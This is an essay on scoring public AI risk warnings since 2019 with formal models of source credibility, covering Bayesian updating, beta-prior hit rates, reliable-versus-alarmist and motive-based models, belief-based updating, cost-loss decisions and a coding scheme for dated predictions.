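# Scoring AI risk warnings since 2019 with models of source credibility

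## AI warnings, false alarms and credibility: the background

Since 2019, AI companies, researchers and campaign groups have warned the public of harms from AI ranging from machine-written spam to human extinction. The worst of these harms have not happened. Critics therefore accuse those who warned of them of "crying wolf", like the boy in Aesop's fable whose neighbors stopped believing him. Whether this is fair depends on how much an audience should lower its trust in a source when the harm doesn't happen, which formal models of source credibility are meant to quantify. Credibility here means the probability an audience assigns to a source being reliable, or the weight it gives the source's next statement.

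### The accusation and the reply

While moderating a panel on AI at The New York Times' *DealBook Summit* (2024), the technology columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem. People were starting to discount their predictions, he said, because companies kept releasing systems and the world had not ended. On the same panel, the investor Sarah Guo made the much broader claim that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world.

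Guo's examples are poor because they involve fears of local harm. Victorian doctors did speculate that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers did protest against overhead electric wires in the 1880s after a run of fatal accidents. Mueller (2026) gives better examples in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. After the First World War, a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilization. In 1979, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving toward nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. A record like this is a reason to start with low trust in anyone who announces the end of civilization. But the record is lopsided, because if a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it.

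Roose's charge is about AI warnings in particular, and it grew louder in the autumn of 2026. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, lists old alarms about lost jobs, "unimaginable risks" and loss of control, and says none has come true. Jones was writing for Pull the Plug, a group that itself campaigns against AI harms. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus fears that after so much talk about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), nobody will listen when it does arrive. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

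People who defend the AI warnings reply that critics almost never cite a specific, dated prediction that failed, and one public call for examples in late 2024 brought in none. Jones's article fits this reply fairly well. The predictions in it whose deadlines have passed are promises rather than warnings. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Elon Musk said fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten years. Jones gives no deadline for the AI harms, so a reader cannot tell whether those warnings failed, have yet to come true, or have already partly come true.

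But if the warners never named dates, they deserve no credit for never missing one. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this opposite charge, that the warnings are unfalsifiable. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that comes closer than anything else to a standard case for AI doom, for lacking the evidence its title calls for. The same prediction cannot be both failed and unfalsifiable, but both charges can be true of a movement if some of its members name dates and others never do.

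### Lying and being wrong

In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the boy calls the villagers out several times when he knows there is no wolf, and when a wolf does come they stay at home. The moral in the Greek version is that nobody believes liars even when they tell the truth. People now say "cry wolf" of anyone who raised an alarm over something that turned out fine, whether or not that person believed the warning.

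Much of the confusion in the AI argument comes from mixing up these two senses. A bad enough event is worth warning about even when it is unlikely. If a source correctly gives a 10 percent chance to each of ten unrelated harms, on average only one of them will happen. The source's hit rate, the share of its warnings that come true, is then 10 percent, and even a better-informed source could not honestly have done better with the same ten harms. How many such failures an audience should tolerate depends on the downsides of acting and how much harm it could prevent. But a careless alarmist could use the same reasoning to excuse an endless series of failed low-probability warnings. Telling the two sources apart requires scoring many of their warnings against what happened, which almost nobody does in public argument.

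Some critics of the AI warnings do mean the older sense, or something close to it. Jones calls the warnings "criti-hype", self-criticism that also advertises a powerful product. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise says the AI industry itself imposed the story of machines destroying humanity. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, is not convinced by the warnings but presumes the researchers who give them are sincere.

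A record of outcomes cannot show whether someone who gave a warning was honest, because liars are sometimes right by luck and honest people are often wrong. Motives and conduct are better evidence. Jacob Coxon, whose warning set off much of the argument in September 2026, resigned from the AI company Anthropic over it. His resignation is some evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right. Credibility models mostly assess reliability, and habitual lying is one of several things that can make a source unreliable.

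### The four outcomes

A source either warns of a harm or does not, and the harm either occurs or does not, which makes four cases.

| | The harm occurs | The harm does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **The source warned** | True warning | False alarm |
| **The source did not warn** | Missed event | Correct all-clear |

A warning counts as a false alarm only once its deadline has passed and its conditions have been met. Until then it is an unfulfilled warning. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for work on AI, expected AI smarter than people within five to twenty years. Nobody can call that forecast a failure before 2043, even if people repeat it many times before then.

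Some sources say that a harm is unlikely or distant. If the harm then occurs, they have given false reassurance, which is arguably a worse mistake than saying nothing. Other public acts fit none of the cells well. For example, a company that withholds a product in case people misuse it is taking a precaution, which the possibility of harm can justify even if the company never forecast that the harm would happen.

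A source that warns at the faintest sign of danger will miss fewer events but raise more false alarms than one that waits for certainty. A source's false alarms alone therefore reveal very little about its judgment. A fair count also needs the harms it caught, the harms it missed and the many occasions when it rightly gave no warning. Those occasions are the hardest to collect because nobody writes news stories about them.

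### How an outcome changes trust

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update trust in a source after seeing whether its prediction came true. For example, a new neighbor says in the morning that it will rain by evening. The listener does not know whether the neighbor studies the forecast or guesses, and gives each possibility a starting probability, or prior, of 50 percent. Suppose it rains 80 percent of the time when someone who studies the forecast predicts rain, and 30 percent of the time when a guesser does, the same as on any other day.

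The day stays dry. The chance of a dry day was 20 percent if the neighbor studies the forecast and 70 percent if the neighbor guesses. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio, about 0.29, which measures how strong the dry day is as evidence for or against the neighbor's credibility. A ratio of 1 would mean that the day was no evidence either way. The listener began with even odds that the neighbor studies the forecast, and multiplying them by the ratio gives odds of 0.29 to one. That is a probability of 22 percent, called the posterior, down from 50 percent before the dry day.

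Now suppose the neighbor says only that there is a 10 percent chance of rain, and the alternative is that the neighbor is a worrier and there was no chance of rain. A dry day had a 90 percent chance if the neighbor is right about the odds and a 100 percent chance if the neighbor is a worrier. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, so the dry day lowers trust in the neighbor only slightly, from 50 percent to 47 percent.

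Several prominent AI warnings have this second form. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10 percent, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Ball notes that Hinton called the estimate "not unreasonable". If the figure were exactly 10 percent, a decade without catastrophe would lower Hubinger's credibility as much as the dry day lowered the neighbor's. A single year without catastrophe would lower it far less. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, a listener's confidence in him would fall from 50 percent to about 49.7 percent.

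Mueller objects to this feature. If people are still here in ten years, he writes, the alarmists can announce that they were "90 percent right". That boast would be wrong, because a quiet decade lowers their credibility relative to anyone who said there was no danger and raises it only relative to people who were surer of doom. Morgenthau thought nuclear war unavoidable, so each peaceful year counted heavily against him. Still, Mueller is right that a cautious warner has little to lose, since the outcome of one 10 percent warning is hardly enough to hold anybody to account.

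A warning is a better test of its source's credibility when it gives a higher probability and a shorter deadline. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November 2026 gave a "maybe 20%" chance that AI problems would make normal life impossible within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. If this doesn't happen within the year, a listener whose trust began at 50 percent should lower it to 44 percent. Ten unrelated 10 percent warnings that all failed to come true would lower the same listener's trust from 50 percent to about 26 percent. Repeating one warning about one decade ten times would not have this effect, because there is only one outcome to check.

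All of this is outcome-based updating, in which the audience waits to see what happens and then revises its trust. People also revise their trust immediately, based on how plausible the claim sounds to them, which is belief-based updating. For example, Jones rates Coxon as less credible for not explaining how AI would wipe out humanity, without waiting for any outcome. With extinction warnings, belief-based updating may be the only kind that can raise trust in the warner before the event, unless smaller signs of the danger appear first.

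### Harms that people prevent

A warning can also look like a false alarm because people acted on it. Engineers warned that computers storing years as two digits might fail when 1999 turned into 2000, and governments and companies spent billions on repairs. The date passed without disaster, and many people remember the episode as a panic, although the repairs were at least part of the reason so little went wrong.

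Prevention pushes the likelihood ratio in the weather example toward 1. Nothing happens if a reliable source warns and its audience acts well, or if an unreliable source warns of a danger that was never there. Because this outcome is about equally likely in both cases, it gives almost no evidence of the source's reliability, and a source whose warnings are always heeded may never be proved right.

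This excuse is easy to abuse, since anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the harm. Checking the claim means asking what people did after the warning, whether their actions could have prevented the harm, and how places that took no precautions fared. If people did little, the absence of harm counts against the warner, as any other failed prediction would.

### The warnings and the two questions

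Four sets of warnings since 2019 make up most of the public record.

- In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text by predicting the next word, and in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) it explained that it was holding back the full version for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam.
- In March 2023 an open letter, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
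- In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive told a US Senate subcommittee of a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI could supply all the missing steps for a biological attack if nobody put safeguards in place, as Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, set out.
- Throughout the period, forecasters have said that AGI is near, and in November 2026, Wennerberg reports, the AI Futures Project expected an AI able to match the work of an AI laboratory's employee sometime in 2027.

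These warnings are hard to score. The first two are precautionary calls, and the pause letter gives no date or probability for any harm. Amodei gave a time frame but made his warning conditional. He also told the senators that Anthropic had already begun adding safeguards, so if the harm does not occur, prevention may be the reason.

How much credibility these sources deserve, given what they said and what happened, is a separate question from how much they have. Ball's claim that most of the industry's predictions were wrong concerns the credibility they deserve, and can be tested by comparing dated statements with their outcomes. Roose's remark that people are starting to discount the predictions describes what people believe, and could be true even if every warner had been scrupulous. Wennerberg declines to judge whether the warnings are correct and asks only why so few people outside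 a small community take them seriously. He thinks tone is part of the reason, because Hubinger announced possible extinction like a fun fact and Shlegeris buried it under dry qualifications. These habits may affect how many people listen, though not how likely the harm is, and only evidence about audiences can show the size of that effect.

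## Choosing a model of how credibility rises and falls

To work out how much credibility a source deserves, we need a rule for turning its record into a level of trust. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have written several such rules, and they give very different answers. Even under the simplest rule, five failed warnings in a row can cut a source's estimated hit rate by a fifth or by more than two-thirds, depending on what the audience believed at the start. It makes sense to pick the rule before looking at the record, because anyone who picks it afterwards can choose the one that gives the verdict they want.

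### Counting hits and failures

A listener can treat a source's hit rate as an unknown number and estimate it from past warnings. The usual tool is the beta distribution, a curve showing how likely the listener thinks each possible hit rate is. It has two settings, a and b, which act like warnings the listener has already seen: a of them came true and b did not. After some real warnings, the estimated hit rate is

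(a + hits) ÷ (a + b + hits + failures)

Someone who starts with Beta(2,18) acts as though two of twenty earlier warnings had come true, so her estimate is 10 percent. Five failures lower it to 2/25, or 8 percent. Someone who starts with Beta(1,1), a flat curve on which every hit rate is equally likely, begins at 50 percent and falls to 1/7, about 14 percent, after the same five failures. The flat start assumes that half of all warnings will come true, which is a strange assumption for warnings about rare disasters. A better prior comes from the record of similar sources, if there is one. For warnings that civilization will end, Mueller's lopsided record of failed prophecies would push the prior close to zero.

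Counting suits a source that issues many similar warnings with clear deadlines, as a weather office does. It assumes that the warnings are independent and about equally bold, and that the source is not getting better or worse. If the source may be changing, the listener can give recent outcomes more weight. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, study an online seller whose reputation score works this way:

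new score = (1 − ρ) × old score + ρ × latest outcome

Here ρ is a fixed weight between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 for an honest statement and 0 for a detected lie. If the same formula were applied to warnings with ρ at 0.1, five failures would lower a score from 10 percent to about 6 percent, compared with 8 percent under Beta(2,18).

Arcaklioglu and Eksin focus mostly on what happens when the record has gaps. Their seller deals in refurbished phones, some of them bad. The platform always records an honest admission that a phone is bad, but it records a lie only if the buyer finds out. Under their formula, if the seller lies about half of the bad phones and buyers catch one lie in five, the seller's honesty score settles at about 83 percent, when the true figure is 50 percent.

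The record of AI warnings has similar gaps. Nobody can score a vague warning as a failure, so counting makes people who avoid dates look more reliable than they are. Counting can also be unfair to people who give warnings, because a warning counts as a failure if people prevented the harm.

A worse problem is that a credible source can have a low hit rate. If a source correctly gives each of five harms a 10 percent chance, there is still a 59 percent chance that none of them happens. A listener whose estimate falls from 10 to 8 percent has therefore learned very little about whether to trust the source. To learn more, she needs to compare the hit rate with the probabilities the source gave.

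### Reliable source or alarmist

A listener can judge a source by comparing two explanations of its record. Suppose 10 percent of the source's warnings come true if it is reliable, and 1 percent if it is alarmist. She can then apply Bayes' rule to its record, as in the example of the neighbor who predicted rain.

Each failure multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by 0.90/0.99, or 0.909. Each hit multiplies them by 0.10/0.01, or 10, so one hit offsets about 24 failures. Starting from even odds, it takes 15 failures in a row to bring the probability of reliability below 20 percent. One hit then restores it to about 70 percent. The slow fall is reasonable because a reliable source would fail 15 times in a row about one time in five, and the fast recovery is reasonable because an alarmist is right only 1 percent of the time.

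Credibility swings much more with bolder warnings. Suppose 80 percent of a reliable source's warnings come true, but only 10 percent of an alarmist's do. If a source is equally likely to be either, one failed warning lowers the probability that it is reliable from 50 to 18 percent. If its next warning comes true, the probability rises to 64 percent.

The listener can use a different pair of rates for each warning, so one record can include both bold and cautious warnings. The two-type model is therefore the best choice for most AI warnings with dates, which are few and vary widely. But somebody has to choose the rates, and most AI warnings do not state a probability. Someone who wants to protect a source can set the reliable rate low, so that failures barely lower its credibility, and someone who wants to discredit it can set the rate high. Anyone doing the calculation honestly will try several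 rates and report how much the result changes.

This model's typical error is to force every source into one of two types. Given a long enough record, the listener would become almost certain that a source was the reliable type if its true rate of correct warnings were 5 percent, and almost certain that it was an alarmist if the rate were 3 percent. The dividing line falls at about 4 percent only because of the rates she chose at the start.

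The multiplication also works only for separate harms. A listener who multiplies by 0.909 each time a source repeats the same warning will lower the source's credibility just for repeating itself.

### When the doubt is about motives

In these calculations, the alarmist is just bad at judging danger. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, instead modeled an audience that is unsure what the source wants. The source may be a friend, who shares the audience's interests, or an enemy, who gains when the audience decides badly. Since anyone can claim to be a friend, the audience has to judge the source by whether its earlier statements proved accurate. An enemy therefore has a reason to build trust by telling the truth for a while, then lie when the stakes are high enough. As Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarize this line of work, sources usually build trust first and exploit it later, which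 destroys it.

If we judge a source by counting its accurate statements, ten of them make the eleventh more believable. Sobel's worry is that an enemy might have made the same ten statements, so the eleventh's credibility depends on whether it is the one worth lying about. An AI company could publish accurate safety results for years, then use the resulting trust to promote a warning that hurts its competitors or an assurance that its own product is safe.

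Building trust and then exploiting it doesn't always benefit the seller, though. In the phone-selling model, Arcaklioglu and Eksin find that when the score adjusts slowly, a seller who alternates between honesty and lying earns no more than one who keeps the score at one well-chosen level. Alternating does earn more when demand is seasonal, so that some periods matter more than others. For a company that wants to influence AI policy, the weeks before an important vote would be such a period.

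In Sobel's model, a single lie can expose an enemy, because a friend has perfect information and never says anything false. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) makes the source's information imperfect. The public then can never be sure whether a false statement was a lie or an honest mistake, so a manipulator can mislead it repeatedly. Forecasts about AI are very noisy, so a few failed ones will rarely reveal the forecaster's motives.

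It can help to treat a source's honesty and ability as separate traits, as *The Confidence Game* (2026) does in its model of people delegating decisions to AI systems. An honest but incompetent forecaster and a skilled manipulator might have the same hit rate, but better data would improve only the honest forecaster's warnings.

Suspicion can also keep honest advisers from saying what they believe. In *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001), an honest adviser worries that the audience will mistake her for a biased one. Suppose the audience sees a 50 percent chance that an adviser is honest. A biased adviser always warns, while an honest one warns only when she sees danger, which she judges correctly 80 percent of the time. If the adviser warns and the harm occurs, trust in her falls to 44 percent even though she was right, because a biased adviser was more likely to give that warning. If the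 harm does not occur, trust falls to 17 percent. She can show that she is honest only by saying that all is well. Morris proves that if advisers care enough about their reputations, the honest ones shade their advice so much that it carries no information.

If alarmists warn more often than reliable sources do, a warning is itself some evidence that its source is an alarmist. The hit-rate calculation omits this evidence because it uses only what happened after each warning. To include it, a listener would need to know how often each type of source stays quiet, and hardly anyone records this.

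### Distrust before any outcome

Many AI warnings have no outcome to count yet, which leaves only belief-based updating, where trust depends on how plausible the claim sounds. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the best-known model of it in 2003. They assume that a reliable source always reports the truth, and that an unreliable one might as well be tossing a coin. If h is the probability the listener gave the claim beforehand, r is her trust in the source, and g is the chance that an unreliable source would make the claim anyway, then

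new trust = hr ÷ (hr + g(1 − r))

new belief in the claim = h(r + g(1 − r)) ÷ (hr + g(1 − r))

A sceptic thinks there is a 2 percent chance that this claim is correct: AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. She has never heard of the speaker, so she starts with 50 percent trust, and she sets g at 0.5. After she hears the claim, her trust in the speaker falls to 4 percent, but her belief in the claim still rises from 2 percent to about 6 percent. A sympathetic listener who already gave the claim an 80 percent chance would go from 50 percent trust to 62 percent on hearing the same words, although nothing has happened yet to show which listener is right.

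Most people would reasonably trust someone less for saying the Earth is flat, without waiting for a test. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) uses this example and reports experiments in which people did revise their trust this way. This becomes a problem when listeners disagree about the claim itself, because each then uses the disputed belief to judge the source.

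The value of g matters a good deal. If unreliable people would make the claim only 5 percent of the time, the sceptic's trust falls to 29 percent instead of 4 percent. An attention-seeker is less likely to give a warning that requires a sacrifice, such as losing a job, so that kind of warning should damage trust less. If extreme warnings are an easy way to get attention, g is high and sceptics have more reason for suspicion.

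In 2011, Erik Olsson published a model that allows for a source worse than a coin toss, one that tends to say the opposite of the truth. The listener keeps a whole curve of possible reliabilities, from 0 for a consistent liar to 1 for a source that is always right. When she hears a claim, she multiplies the height of the curve at each reliability x by

xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)

and rescales it. The average of the curve is her trust in the source. If M is that average before the claim, her new belief in the claim is

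Mh ÷ (Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h))

Suppose the sceptic starts with Beta(2,1), an average trust of 67 percent, and again gives the claim a 2 percent chance. After one warning, her trust is 51 percent and her belief in the claim is 3.9 percent. After the speaker repeats it, her trust falls to 41 percent and her belief rises only to 4.1 percent. Because her trust is now below 50 percent, she takes anything the speaker says as evidence of the opposite. A third warning lowers her belief to 2.9 percent, even though no deadline has passed.

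Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, tested both models to see whether revising trust this way makes listeners more accurate. Simulated listeners heard ten reports from one source about a single claim, which was either true or false. The researchers varied how reliable the source was and how often such claims were true, and ran each combination a thousand times. They scored each listener by the squared gap between her final belief and the truth. For comparison, they added a listener whose trust stayed fixed at about 66 percent.

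When the listeners began with no information about the claim, those who kept revising their trust did hardly any better than the one who never revised it. None of them could recognize a consistent liar. A listener who starts with mild trust believes the first lie a little, which makes the second lie sound more plausible and the liar more trustworthy. Starting neutral doesn't help, because a listener with exactly 50 percent trust in Olsson's model learns nothing from the source.

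Merdes and colleagues then told the listeners how often claims of this kind were true. This helped Olsson's listeners judge the source, especially when such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, but it only modestly improved their beliefs about the claim itself. In those extreme cases, the listeners relied so heavily on their prior expectations that they almost ignored the reports. The sceptic who gives an extinction warning a 2 percent chance of being true is in much the same position, except that nobody can tell her how often such warnings are true.

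A further difficulty arises when one source makes several reports. If the listener updates after each report, their order affects her final beliefs, which is hard to defend as rational. She can avoid this by considering all the reports together, but then her initial trust in the source governs how she reads each one, and more reports never remove its influence. In the Bovens and Hartmann model, she would also have to drop her trust to zero as soon as the source contradicted itself. The listener would then treat a forecaster who changed her mind about a claim after seeing better evidence as someone answering at random.

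Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model can build an accurate estimate of reliability without a record of past successes to start from. Belief-based updating can explain how two people hear the same warning about AI and form opposite views of the speaker, but because of this limit it can't show which of them is right.

### When to act on a warning

A warning can be worth acting on even when trust in its source is low. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would prevent, and p the probability of that loss if no one acts. Acting costs C whatever happens, and doing nothing loses pL on average, so acting is better when p is greater than C/L, the cost-loss ratio. If acting would remove only half of the danger, this threshold doubles.

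The p in this rule is the chance of the harm given the warning, not the source's credibility. In the 10 percent and 1 percent example, a listener who starts at even odds between the two rates gives the next warning a 5.5 percent chance of coming true. After 15 failures, her trust in the source has fallen to 19 percent, but she still gives the next warning a 2.7 percent chance of coming true. If acting costs a hundredth of the loss, she should still act. If it costs a twenty-fifth, she should have stopped acting on the warnings after the eighth failure.

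On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, the AI researcher Katja Grace applies the same reasoning to the fable. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than turning out for nothing, she writes, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. At that point the villagers have turned out 100 times to prevent a loss as bad as 100 wasted trips, so they break even. Anyone who mocks the boy after his third honest mistake is applying a much stricter standard than that ratio justifies.

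But the calculation depends on who bears the losses. The shepherd may have a ratio of 1 to 100, while his neighbors, who lose a morning's work and own none of the sheep, have a ratio of 1 to 10. They can tolerate only nine false alarms for each real wolf. So even if nobody lies or makes a mistake about probability, the shepherd will still find a twentieth alarm worth raising after his neighbors have stopped coming, and they will not come for the twenty-first even if there is a wolf.

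Grace's 99 is also an average over many alarms, and villagers living through a bad run have to estimate that average. If they start from a flat Beta(1,1) prior, the neighbors give up after nine straight failures, when their estimated chance that an alarm is true falls to 1/11, and the shepherd gives up after 99. If they start from Beta(2,18), the neighbors give up after the first failure and the shepherd after 181. The number of false alarms an audience tolerates therefore depends on its prior as well as its costs.

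*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models an authority and an evacuee who both know that their ratios differ. The authority sees the reading of an imperfect detector and decides whether to order an evacuation, while the evacuee sees only the order. If the authority has more to gain from evacuating than the evacuee does, it will sometimes give the order even when the detector signals no danger. The evacuee knows this and sometimes stays put.

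Suppose, for example, that a wolf comes on 5 percent of nights and the shepherd's dog is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not a wolf is there. If the dog barks, the chance of a wolf is 17 percent. If it stays quiet, the chance is still 1.3 percent, which is enough for the shepherd to want help. But if he calls every night, his call carries no information, the chance of a wolf stays at 5 percent, and the neighbors stay in bed. If the dog is right 90 percent of the time, the chance of a wolf on a quiet night is only 0.6 percent. The shepherd no longer wants to call on quiet nights, so a call means a 32 percent chance of a wolf, and the neighbors come.

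Rigos and colleagues therefore recommend restoring trust through better detection. They note that making the order more expensive to give would also restore trust, but wastefully. For AI, better detection would mean tests that separate dangerous systems from safe ones well enough that a company or safety group has no reason to warn about the safe ones.

The cost-loss rule gives little guidance when the loss is human extinction, because L is then so large that almost any probability justifies almost any cost. People who oppose a pause in AI development may also disagree with its supporters about C, for example because they think more people would die if new medicines arrived later. They can reject the pause without thinking its supporters are unreliable.

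### Which model to use

The choice of credibility model depends mainly on whether a warning has a deadline and how many comparable warnings the source has given. A precautionary decision, such as withholding an AI model, needs the cost-loss rule because it may not contain a forecast to score.

| Kind of warning | Suitable model | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar warnings with deadlines | Counting with a beta prior | Mistaking a low hit rate for low credibility; gaps in the record |
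| A few dated warnings of differing boldness | Two types, reliable or alarmist | The choice of rates decides the result |
| Warnings or assurances from a source with something to gain | Two types that differ in motive, as in Sobel | A good record may be preparation for a lie; honest mistakes look like dishonest ones |
| Warnings with no deadline, or whose outcome nobody could record | Belief-based updating, only to describe how audiences react | The listener's own prior comes back as a verdict on the source |
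| Precautionary calls | Cost-loss rule | People with different costs reach different answers; a huge loss justifies anything |

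## Turning public statements into entries that can be scored

Counting and the two-type model both require a list of past warnings and their outcomes. For AI, someone has to build that list from speeches, testimony, press releases and interviews, few of which were meant to be scored. The decisions made in building it can change the result as much as the choice of model.

### Choosing the statements

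Scorers have to decide which kinds of statements to include before they check outcomes. Otherwise they will include famous warnings that failed, because those are widely remembered, and miss modest ones that came true.

In *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, Donaldson, Doubleday and other American students faced the same problem with pundits. They began with the most widely read newspaper columnists and the most frequent guests on three Sunday talk shows around the 2008 US election. They searched 20 randomly chosen columns per columnist for predictions. The final sample had 472 predictions by 26 people, according to Hamilton College's *Pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study*. But they replaced anyone who had made fewer than five testable predictions, which left the vaguest pundits out of the sample.

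A fair rule for AI might include everything that the heads of the largest AI companies, the most-cited researchers and the main campaign groups have said about future harm in testimony and official publications since 2019. Vague statements should stay on the list even though they can't be scored. *Futurist predictions* sets aside John Naisbitt's forecasts as too vague to score, and anyone deciding whether to listen to a forecaster would want to know that.

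The list also needs to include warnings that came true, which a collection of only notorious false alarms would miss. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University studied 31 controversies over technology and health, all from a list that another researcher had published in 1977. He found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*.

### The coding sheet

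Each warning gets one entry, and the person filling it in, the coder, works from the original words.

| Field | What the coder writes |
|---|---|
| Source | The person who spoke, or the organization that published the statement |
| Date | When the source first made the statement, with later repetitions listed beside it |
| Hazard | The harm, in the source's own words, and what would count as its happening |
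| Probability | The source's number, or a blank |
| Deadline | The source's date, or a blank |
| Condition | Anything that has to be true first, such as "if nobody adds safeguards" |
| Requested action | What the source wants people to do |
| State | One of the five below |

Checking the original source often changes the entry. Jones writes that "unimaginable risks were imminent" three and five years ago, but links to a newspaper report on a May 2023 statement in which AI industry leaders asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. They did not say it was imminent. Headlines can also be stronger than the text below them. In July 2025 the protest group Stop AI published a press release headed "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!", but in the text it wrote only that the danger "might well be imminent", and cited a survey in which AI researchers put the chance of extinction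 from AGI at 19 percent (Stop AI, 2025).

Once the fields are full, the coder assigns a state:

- Fulfilled, if the harm occurred by the deadline and under the stated condition.
- Partly confirmed, if the harm has not occurred but there is good evidence that its mechanism or an early stage of it is real.
- Expired, if the deadline passed and the condition held but the harm did not occur. This is a false alarm.
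- Still open, if the deadline lies ahead or the source never gave one.
- Possibly prevented, if the deadline passed without the harm but people took steps that could have stopped it. The coder has to name the steps.

A fulfilled warning counts as a hit and an expired one as a failure. Open warnings are left out, and warnings about events that may have been prevented get almost no weight. Partly confirmed warnings are hard to score, especially if the deadline has passed, so it is best to run the calculation with and without counting them as failures.

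If a warning depends on a condition that never came about, it is not scored, as in the work of Donaldson and colleagues. But conditions can be hard to judge. Armstrong and Sotala, who sorted past statements about AI into types, give the example of a 1994 argument that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. A coder has to decide whether such an AI exists before looking at the unemployment figures.

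Precautionary calls, such as the delayed release of GPT-2 and the pause letter, also go on the sheet, but they get a state only if they contain a forecast.

### Reading "could", "may" and "soon"

Donaldson and colleagues placed predictive words on a scale from 1 (no chance) to 5 (certain). A pundit gained a point for a prediction on the correct side of the scale, lost one for a prediction on the wrong side, and got nothing for a hedge in the middle. The economist Paul Krugman had 15 right, one wrong and one hedge, so he scored (15 − 1) ÷ 17 × 10, or 8.2 out of 10.

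Scoring a forecast as correct when the outcome it rated more likely happens works tolerably for elections, but would give meaningless scores for warnings about rare harms. Someone who gave a catastrophe a 10 percent chance would earn a point whenever it didn't happen. The rule would apply in earnest the reasoning Mueller joked about, in which alarmists declare themselves 90 percent right.

Many AI warnings give no probability, only "could" or "may". If the coder reads "could" as "will", she will score almost every such warning as false. If she reads it as "is not impossible", no outcome can ever count against the speaker. She should leave the probability blank and run the calculation with several values, perhaps 5, 20 and 50 percent.

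Dates need similar care. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the instructions to volunteers judging the futurist Ray Kurzweil include a made-up forecast of a major pandemic "in 2018". Volunteers were to rate it false or weakly false, but to rate it true or weakly true if it had said "around 2018". If a warning says "soon", the coder has to choose a number of years before checking the outcome, and record that she set the deadline herself.

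### Whose record it is

Stop AI also shows why an organization and its members need separate entries. In October 2024 the group announced that some experts thought AGI could arrive that year. The organizer who posted the announcement in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) added that "AGI in a year" made no sense. The group had also put the chance that AGI would cause human extinction above 99 percent. The organizer defended that figure only for the long run, which sets no deadline, so the warning may never be resolved.

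Keeping a record for a whole movement is harder still. PauseAI US, another protest group, has said it does not work with Stop AI, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Barnett and colleagues, who are critics, complain that no single text unifies the AI safety community. A movement's record therefore has to come from a sample of its members, and its loudest group does not represent the rest well.

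Repetition can also inflate a record. US Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson made 22 of the predictions in the pundit study. Many of them reworded the same optimistic claim about the economy, yet all 22 counted towards his respectable score of 5.5. It is better to allow one entry for each combination of source, harm and deadline, and to add another only when the source changes the harm, the date or the probability, or warns about a different system.

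That last case is contentious. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* imagines someone taking ever larger doses of an untested drug while a friend warns each time that it may not be safe. Doses of 100, 250 and 500 milligrams do no harm and the friend becomes a laughingstock, but 1,000 milligrams is fatal. The moral is that "maybe this will happen now" is not a failed prediction when the event doesn't happen.

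This is right about any one dose but too generous to the friend over a long series. If the friend put the chance of harm at 20 percent per dose, three safe doses in a row would be unremarkable, since the chance of that is 51 percent. The chance of ten in a row is only 11 percent, so that would be fair evidence that the friend worries too much. Warnings about successive AI models should therefore get separate entries if each is a warning that the particular model may do the harm.

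### Who judges

Two people should code each statement separately and then compare, as the students did. Hiding the speaker's name would also help. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes an earlier exercise in which nine volunteers rated some of 172 statements, each working through them in a different random order, and could answer "cannot decide". Even careful judges can differ widely. One reader who required every part of a Kurzweil prediction to be right put his success rate at 10 to 20 percent, while a judge who accepted predictions that were mostly right had put it above 50 percent.

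Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe a review of 88 health and environmental scares that critics had called false alarms. The reviewers accepted the label only if regulators had acted and scientists later had at least 67 percent confidence that the feared risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions, including saccharin and the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States. About a third were real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled.

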